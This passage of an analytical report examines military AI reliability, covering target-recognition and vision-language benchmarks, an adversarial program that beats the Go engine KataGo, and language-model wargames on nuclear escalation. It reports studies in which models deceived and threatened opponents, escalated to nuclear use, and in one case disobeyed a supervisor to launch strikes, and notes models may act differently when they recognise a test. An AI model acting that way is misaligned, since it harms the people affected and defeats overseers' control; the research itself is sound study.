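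Michael's best examples also fit Claude poorly. Telling a warhead from a decoy in space is a job for sensors and software built to read them, and he did not explain in either interview what a language model would add. According to the Hoover Institution essay, the Navy's Close-In Weapon System and the Army's Patriot can already fire on their own, and neither contains AI in the modern sense. So a person can support automatic defenses against missiles and still doubt that Claude should run them. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in using AI for lethal autonomous operations, although Michael was saying that he needed a partner for autonomy. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Parnell meant only weapons that kill people and Michael mainly meant defenses against missiles and drones.

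The courts have not settled the question of reliability. In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action in a separate challenge under another statute. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The two rulings concern motive and authority, and a judge could accept either without deciding how Claude would perform in a weapon.

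### When one system contains another

These distinctions may seem increasingly obsolete. Maven's targeting software used Claude during the Iran campaign, and general models can now control robots, at least in simulation. Wood and colleagues concede in a footnote that other kinds of systems may contain a language model, which complicates their account. The Hoover essay describes how far this could go. In its scenario, a drone recognizes a target and sends its position to a command center. An agent there, with orders to win control of the air, chooses a weapon and passes the firing order to a missile battery.

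Each part of such a chain still fails in its own way. Suppose the drone's classifier, the software that merges reports and the agent that picks the weapon are each right 95 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole chain is right about 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). An agent can improve the chain by asking for a second look from a different sensor. If that sensor is equally accurate and errs independently, both looks will be wrong only about once in 400 cases. An enemy will try to make these errors coincide, for instance with a decoy that has both the shape and the heat of a tank. To predict how the chain will perform, an analyst needs to know how each part fails and whether one deception can fool several of them, and results for "AI" in general would not help with either.

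If a single general model replaced all the parts, differences between techniques would matter much less, but the jobs would still differ. A model's record at summarizing regulations does not show how often it would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, so someone would have to measure both. The consequences of an error also depend on whether the model informs a person, recommends an action or carries it out. An officer who reads a mistaken summary may notice the mistake before acting on it, but if the same model controls the weapon, it may fire before anyone notices.

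Wood and colleagues suggest that policy writers state four things whenever they use the term: how the system was designed or trained, what it can do, which step of the work it performs, and who controls it. Claude, for example, could be described as a language model that analyzes text and images to propose targets, with an officer approving each one. It could also be described as the same model selecting targets and firing without anyone's approval. The two descriptions differ only in which step the model performs and who controls it, but Amodei's warning about reliability concerned the second use, and he did not object to Claude's use in operational planning.

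## Tests of image recognition and of superhuman game players

The claim that military AI is brittle rests largely on a few reports about perception-and-targeting AI, and the best known are now several years old. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. The testers then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent.

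The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change reduced accuracy. The article also omits the program's name, its accuracy before the switch and the number of images. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He found the false confidence more worrying than the errors, with good reason, since an operator who trusts the confidence score can't tell which detections to check.

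Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven, which later served in the Iran campaign, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, and reportedly less often in snow. Analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 percent of the time. The corps had practiced with AI targeting for years. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

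The percentages came without a test protocol, so it is unclear whether people and software saw the same images or how long the analysts had. "60 percent" is also ambiguous. In an area with 100 tanks, it could describe software that finds 60 of them with no false alarms, or software that finds all 100 but also flags 67 tractors. The second would be far more dangerous if connected to a weapon. The comparison with analysts also ignores speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of images from the satellite company Maxar. Even mediocre software is useful for images that nobody would otherwise review.

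### Captions in place of labels

Maven also shows how much labelling the older approach needed. According to the *Project Maven* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, its training set had at least four million images of military objects, all labelled by people. Foundation models avoid much of this work by learning from the text that already accompanies an enormous number of pictures on the web.

A common method trains two neural networks together. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts both so that each image's list resembles the list for its own caption more than the lists for other captions. *SARVLM* (2025), a paper that applies the method to radar images, gives the objective for a batch of *N* image-caption pairs. In slightly simplified notation, training minimizes

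L = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image *i* from the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption *i*. Suppose there are two captions, τ is 0.1, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to the right caption and 0.2 to the wrong one. The probability of picking the right caption is then e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73 percent, and further training moves it toward 100 percent.

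Once the network is trained, a user can type "a tank" and "a tractor" and see which phrase is closer to a new picture. This is called zero-shot recognition because the user supplies no labelled examples of either class. Developers can also connect the image network to a language model to make a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. In few-shot use, the prompt includes a handful of labelled examples, and the model's weights stay the same. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) compares models given no examples with models given three or five. An army with five photographs of a new missile launcher could include them in the prompt. However, the main tests of general models on military pictures have been zero-shot, so they don't measure how much those photographs would help.

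### Scores on military images

*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025), from Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory, tested general models on eight kinds of military vehicle. The general models were poor at locating objects, so the team used a separate detector to draw a box around each vehicle, and the general model then named what was in the box. Given a list of names to choose from and a prompt to reason through the vehicle's features, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 73.6 percent of the time at one kilometer, 73.5 percent at two, and 36.4 percent between three and five. CLIP, an early model trained by matching images with captions, scored 18.4 percent at one kilometer.

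Nobody had trained GPT-4o for this task, so its score at short range is evidence against the claim that recognizing each new target requires a large set of labelled images. The score dropped at long range more because of the camera than because of what the model had learned. A distant vehicle fills few pixels, so a longer lens might improve the score more than a better model would.

Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, ran a larger test, *RRS-10K*. They collected 10,738 satellite images of launch sites, radar stations, ports, barracks, airports and training grounds, and put mostly multiple-choice questions about them to 43 vision-language models, again without examples. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had the best average, 71.4 percent. It classified 87.9 percent of the scenes correctly but scored 66.7 percent on questions about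 what a facility was for. GPT-5.4 scored 41 percent on scene classification, well below the 77 percent of the much older GPT-4o, so newer models don't always do better on unusual images. None of the 43 is among the strongest models at the end of 2026.

The models did worst at drawing a box around an object described in words, a skill that is very important for a weapon. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 49.9 percent, and the average was 4.7 percent. These scores may exaggerate the weakness, because Gemini-3-Flash and several models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored exactly zero, which could mean that they wrote coordinates in a format the test didn't expect. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage, because Lai and colleagues used it to draft the descriptions, which people then checked.

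Specialized detectors can draw boxes, but they have trouble with the view from above. The detectors in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) accept any class name as text. Their developers trained them on pictures taken at ground level, where a car's wheels are visible, but the wheels are hidden from directly overhead. One of these detectors, Grounding DINO, scores 52.5 out of 100 on a standard set of everyday photographs. On drone images, a detector of the same kind called YOLO-World scored only 8.59. *Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) reports that training on drone pictures raised this score to 12.2, which is still poor.

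Radar images look even less like web photographs. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from reflected radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. *SARVLM* tested whether models could match 5,000 radar images with their captions. Models trained on ordinary photographs, including some further trained on optical satellite images, averaged between 0.2 and 0.6 percent, while random guessing would score about 0.1 percent. A model trained on more than 1.7 million radar image-text pairs reached about 30 percent.

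So a new sensor can bring back the need for data, though not always in full. In another of *SARVLM*'s tests, the developers left a general image model unchanged and trained only a final layer, using 2,747 labelled radar images of ten military vehicle types. The general model reached 79.5 percent, against 86.6 for the best model trained on radar. But this test was easy, because the radar looked down at 17 degrees in the training images and at 15 in the test images, a far smaller change than the one in the Air Force trial.

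Once adapted to radar, such models are about as good as specialized detectors. *SARVLM*'s detector scored 57.4 on a large mixed collection, compared with 57.3 for the best earlier radar detector, and was slightly behind on aircraft but clearly ahead on ships. Matching text to one object among several remains hard in radar images too. In *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025), most models identified targets correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but they fell below 40 percent when they had to match a description to the right object in a scene with several.

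Armies can also generate some of the missing data. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) describes a method that uses optical images to help build three-dimensional models of targets, then simulates how they would appear on radar. This could supply data on a launcher that an enemy rarely brings into the open, if the simulated details are accurate.

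The tests weaken the argument that AI needs too much data, especially when military images resemble those on the web. Armies still need relevant data for unusual sensors and angles, but they can do more with a few thousand labelled images than they once could.

### Bad weather and hidden vehicles

Broad training also seems to help with damaged images. In *REOBench* (2025), a test on satellite and aerial pictures, many models trained on images alone lost more than 20 percent of their performance at classifying scenes when noise, haze or similar corruption was added. Models trained on images and text mostly lost less than 10 percent, though their advantage was smaller for detecting objects. According to *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025), a model trained specifically for satellite and aerial images also did well at detection, losing an average of 4.4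 points across 12 kinds of corruption.

Other tests found larger losses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) distorted general test images in 133 ways. A mild blur, like a view through frosted glass, lowered the models' scores by about 8 points on one test, and some changes to an image's resolution or shape lowered scores by up to 34. The distortions that looked worst to people were often not the most harmful, so an officer can't easily judge by eye when to distrust the software. Combinations of distortions were even worse for the 29 models in *SenseBench* (2026). The models often wrote fluent reports on an image's defects that did not match the image.

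Ranasinghe and colleagues added simulated rain to 200 synthetic desert scenes. GPT-4o's score fell about three points with one prompt and rose about two with another, changes too small to mean much with so few images. But in one badly degraded image, it called a tank a boat, citing the "curved hull" and the surrounding water.

Real fog can make a camera useless. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) reports tests in fog and light snow, neither of which had appeared in training. Systems were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. A camera-based system scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while radar-based systems using a similar language model stayed above 0.44. The improvement came from changing the sensor rather than from using a more intelligent model.

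None of these tests includes an enemy. Lai and colleagues covered random patches of their images, whereas soldiers cover the parts that identify a launcher. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times in 2026 that autonomous targeting is effective in massive offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". The best measurements of what an adaptive opponent can do to a very skilled system come from a board game.

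### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search algorithm looks ahead from the most promising moves. With enough search, KataGo plays far better than any person.

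Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, with access to the network's output for any position but not to its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search ahead, and training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

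The researchers then blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. When they repeated the training, the new attacker learned a more serious attack, in which it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often did not fall until one move before the capture. KataGo is far more skilled than the systems Simpson worried about, but it showed the same false confidence.

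The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

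KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against the repaired program at 4,096 steps. A follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), tested three defenses more thoroughly. The table combines its results with figures from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

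| Defense | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
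| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of neural network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search usually helped the programs defend themselves, and training against a known trick worked well and required few resources. But the training did not generalize. A program that had practiced on thousands of rings could still lose to a slightly altered one, even though people see little difference between them. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that several of the supposedly new attacks were still attacks on rings. So the program may have one deep flaw and a few smaller ones rather than an endless number of separate flaws.

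### Present methods or learning as such

The Go experiments show that even superhuman skill doesn't automatically remove brittleness. But they don't show that every learning system must be this easy to beat.

One possible cause of the weakness was the type of neural network. All the programs known to be vulnerable to the ring attack appeared to use convolutional networks, which analyze small patches of the board and combine the results. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals but still lost to the ring attack.

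That leaves self-play as a likely cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out deep learning more generally. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter a strategy that those copies don't use. In theory, idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and real training covers only a tiny fraction of them. Other methods train a program against varied opponents or aim directly at strategies that are hard to exploit, and some have succeeded in poker and the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues suggest these methods as remedies for Go but did not test them.

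*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that targeted attacks hurt self-play programs across five algorithms and seven environments. One of the algorithms stores its knowledge in a table and uses no neural network, which is some evidence that deep learning isn't the only cause of the weakness. But the attacker in these experiments could remove moves from its opponent's options. Any player would suffer from losing its best moves, so the result is weaker evidence of hidden misunderstandings than the Go games are.

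Human players are better evidence that the ring problem comes from present methods. They also learn from experience, but novices can defend against the trick once someone explains it. KataGo can't take in an explanation, but a frontier model can read a warning. An AI that matched people at most mental work should be able to apply that warning at least as well as a novice. That would make repairs much faster, but only after someone had noticed the fault. People still fall for deception after centuries of military experience with it, so general intelligence is unlikely to remove every weakness.

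The seriousness of a weakness depends largely on how easily an enemy can find it. Wang and colleagues' attacker could practice against KataGo without limit, a chance an army would try to deny its enemy. Secrecy does help, since without further training the ring attacker won only 6.1 percent of games against one other superhuman program and 3.5 percent against another. But a captured drone may contain the software an enemy needs, and people later used the ring trick by hand to beat several other programs. Tseng and colleagues suggest systems that keep updating themselves as opponents probe them. Armies may resist this because they want to test a fixed version before they trust it, even though an enemy can also practice against a fixed version.

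Many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years after its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, no one had exploited these faults. Only a computer search found them. A state with far better AI than its enemy might therefore win a war before the enemy found a fault, but a state fighting an equal would have to expect the other side's AI to search for faults from the start.

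## Wargame experiments with language models

KataGo's programmers gave it one aim, to win at Go. A language model that advises a commander has no such fixed aim, and its developers can't say in advance what it will recommend in a crisis. Armed forces have a practical reason to find out. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that companies including Scale AI began work in March 2025 on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project in which language models will draft operational plans for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

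In these wargames, a program gives a language model a role, such as president or military adviser, and describes the countries and the crisis. The model picks an action, usually from a menu that may range from peace talks to nuclear war, and often writes out its reasoning. Some experiments stop after one decision. In others, the program works out the consequences, adds them to the next prompt and has the model choose again, for as many as 40 turns. The same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers usually run each game or question several times. They score the choices for escalation, consistency or compliance with the law of war.

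In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each play eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that every model escalated, sometimes suddenly and occasionally as far as nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and barely adjusted to different kinds of opponent.

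### How readily models use nuclear weapons

Payne's own experiment was much longer and used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

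At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two wars resulted from a rule that imitates accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action.

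GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons or worse every time. Payne thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback may have given GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that the prospect of certain defeat can override. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.

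The game's rules reward escalation. Each turn, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead wins. The models could see past outcomes, so they could learn that restraint loses territory. Some of the prompts also encourage escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the briefing included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the deadlines and the stories varied together, so he can't fully separate their effects. But time pressure may matter, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games about mining rights, where the briefing did not mention such weapons. Payne adds that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested.

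*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and from Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in military language models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country and the wording to turn these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

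In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Together with nuclear use, they made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE 4.5 and 23 percent from GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than most.

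The gap between 95 percent and 2 percent arises partly because Payne measured the share of games with any nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues measured the share of answers that chose it. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). That is about half of Payne's figure, and his game's rules and prompts are the most likely reason for the rest.

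*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a set-up that favors nuclear use even more. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent had none and could not retaliate. The models were told that their country's leaders expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. A launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time, even when its side was about to win anyway. Its behavior therefore varies greatly from one experiment to another.

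| Set-up | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, no deadline | Used nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| Crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, with a deadline | Used them in every game |
| Expert-written dilemmas with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Defenseless opponent, instructions to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

These figures are consistent with a model that largely adopts whatever objective the prompt gives it and uses nuclear weapons when little else would achieve that objective, or when the prompt gives no reason to avoid them. They don't show that GPT-5.2 is hawkish or dovish in general.

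### Legal limits and missing information

Most wars involve no nuclear decision, so a staff officer is more likely to ask a model how to take a village. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model wrote a plan, and three language models scored it against checklists designed by military lawyers. The checklists covered legality and the quality of the decision, including the choice of targets, timing and the protection of friendly troops.

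Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a decision quality of 0.84 out of 1 and legal compliance of 92 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.17 and 31 percent. When the researchers compressed it to save memory, its legal compliance fell to 7.5 percent. An army can't always use the larger model, because a unit under jamming may have no link to a data center.

Li and colleagues then deleted sentences from the briefings. Claude's decision quality fell to 0.82 with 20 percent of the information missing, 0.74 with 40 percent missing, and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. Replacing 40 percent of the information with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources did more damage than deleting it, lowering Claude's score to 0.48. The models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the details about terrain and civilians were missing but the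 troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers. When two reports conflicted, they tended to believe one and ignore the other.

This is a form of brittleness in general models, and an enemy could exploit it by planting false reports. But human officers would also plan worse with most of a briefing missing, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real combat is more complicated than their scenarios and that language models can be biased judges. All three judges were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, their verdicts matched human experts' verdicts 85 to 93 percent of the time.

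Drinkall studied targeting in an air war, using the older models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He ran 90 simulations, each with six fictional countries and 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian site, including a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one country attacked such a site in 16.7 percent of Gemini's simulations and 66.7 percent of Llama's, with GPT-4o in between. The average number of these attacks per simulation ranged from 0.9 for Gemini to 3.47 for Llama.

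If every country had picked three actions at random each turn, a simulation would have had about 42 attacks on civilian sites. The models therefore mostly avoided such attacks, but a military staff that followed the law would never propose one. Average expected civilian casualties per strike on civilian sites and sites with both civilian and military uses also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall cautions that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, that the casualty figures are rough estimates, and that he had no human players for comparison.

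### How much the prompt matters

Elbaum and Panter think such findings have caused too much alarm. They reran Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tested simple ways to reduce escalation, running each ten times. One lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The others added a few dozen words to the prompt.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
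|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Instruction to think through ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They concede that they tested only one model with a fixed menu and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. That omission matters because a government that wants to avoid needless escalation still doesn't want an adviser that backs down whenever an opponent pushes, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games without a deadline.

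Small changes to a prompt can increase a model's escalation as well as reduce it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over Greenland in which all eight models escalated more after prompts that primed them for coercion. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation.

Even prompt changes that seem neutral can have large effects. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt to do all analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93 percent. When the added instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. An officer who asks only for a careful analysis could therefore get a different recommendation without knowing why.

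The same model also does not always give the same answer to the same question. Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This difference may be partly reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

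A lower temperature would make the answers more consistent, but consistency is a poor indicator of safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

### What a game can show

It is hard to say whether models are more warlike than people, because few experiments include people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and neither did Payne. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students, giving the models the same briefings and menus of options that the students had used in four exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent of the time in the second, which only three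 of the exercises had.

Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices 17 to 33 percent of the time. By the second round, the models matched them about as often as random picks would have. This doesn't mean the models chose worse than the students, and another group of students might have disagreed with the first group just as often.

Solopova and colleagues also found that the models justified their choices mostly by appealing to cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning. In Payne's study, models deceived, threatened and exploited their opponents. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so the difference is unlikely to come only from which models they used. Payne warned leaders in their briefings that backing down would bring disaster, whereas the students' exercises offered a range of diplomatic and economic measures.

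The absence of real deaths in a simulation affects human players as well as models. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead human players to escalate because the games hide the human suffering. Real crises don't provide a good standard of comparison either. As Payne points out, no great-power crisis has ever ended in nuclear use, so nobody knows what leaders would do under the pressures he simulated.

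Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model may therefore treat launching missiles as harmless, as a player would. A model that recognizes a test could also behave better than usual, if it has learned which answers evaluators prefer. None of these studies reports how often models identified the scenario as a possible test, so the results could be biased in either direction. The experiments are good evidence that a model can recommend a given action and of what makes that recommendation more likely, but weak evidence of how often it would do so in a real headquarters.

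### Whether newer models do better

The newer models seem to reason better about opponents. The models in Lamparth's study hardly distinguished between types of opponent, while those in Payne's tracked each other's reputations and tried to use them. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which built trust, and then went further than announced in 70 percent of its mid-level actions.

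There is no similar sign that more capable models escalate less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and in some simulations models disobeyed their supervisor and launched nuclear strikes.

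It is also unclear whether models' answers have become more consistent. Earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a military crisis or repeating the question changed the models' decisions, and the 2026 results show that both problems persist. Measuring a trend directly would require testing many successive generations of one model in the same game. Rivera's game included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but two old models can't show how newer ones are changing. None of the studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

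### Failures of ability and failures of disposition

Whether more capable models will fix these problems depends on what causes them. A model may lack the ability to work out what is happening, what would succeed or which rules apply. Or it may be able to work these things out but be disposed to choose something that the law, or the people it serves, would reject. More capable models should make fewer mistakes of ability, but they won't necessarily have better dispositions, and a model with a bad disposition may become more dangerous as it gets better at planning.

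Many of the errors in *WARBENCH* look like failures of ability. Models that named the relevant legal limits more often also complied with them more often, so Li and colleagues conclude that the main problem was failing to recognize the limits. When models reasoned at length before answering, the share of illegal choices fell by about a quarter to a third for the four large models tested this way, but by only 6 percent for a small one. The large models had apparently learned rules that they sometimes failed to apply, while the small one may not have learned them.

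In Drinkall's simulations, by contrast, the menu explicitly identified the target as a refugee camp. A model needed to infer little to know what it was choosing to bomb, so disposition is the more likely explanation, although Drinkall did not analyze the models' written reasoning.

Payne's games contain both kinds of failure. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike. Yet just before GPT-5.2's nuclear attack, Gemini predicted that it would only make another threat. Gemini drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 recognized that opponents were taking advantage of its restraint but stayed restrained. Its forecasts were also too optimistic, but better forecasts alone might not have changed its behavior.

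Rivera's experiment provides the best evidence that a model's disposition can vary separately from its ability. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback, escalated most. It had much the same underlying knowledge as the regular GPT-4, so the difference in escalation probably came from how OpenAI had trained the two versions to behave.

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into prediction and judgment. Greater ability improves a model's predictions of what will happen, but its disposition affects judgment, the value it puts on each outcome. Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that somebody has to supply those values, but a model will still answer when the prompt leaves them out. Touchent's prompt did not mention morality, yet Claude often refused to launch when it reasoned in Japanese, citing the "moral cost", and often launched when it reasoned in English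 because a launch removed all uncertainty. A commander who asks only how to win will therefore get an answer that depends on how the model values enemy lives, and that value may change with the language the model reasons in.

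## Tests of planning, factual accuracy and long tasks

Most of a staff officer's questions are narrow, such as which aircraft should carry which weapon to a target, or where a missing enemy battalion has gone. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments on questions like the first, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

### Battle plans in eight seconds

DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do the job by hand, then had two weeks to build tools for it. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the AI tools produced ten courses of action, or detailed attack plans, in about eight seconds. People produced three in about 16 minutes, so the AI was roughly 400 times as fast per plan.

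Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiment, gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A plan might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target. Such a mistake is harder to catch than an absurd one because the checker has to know about sensors.

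The official account is more favorable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the human crews also made mistakes. Henley adds that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

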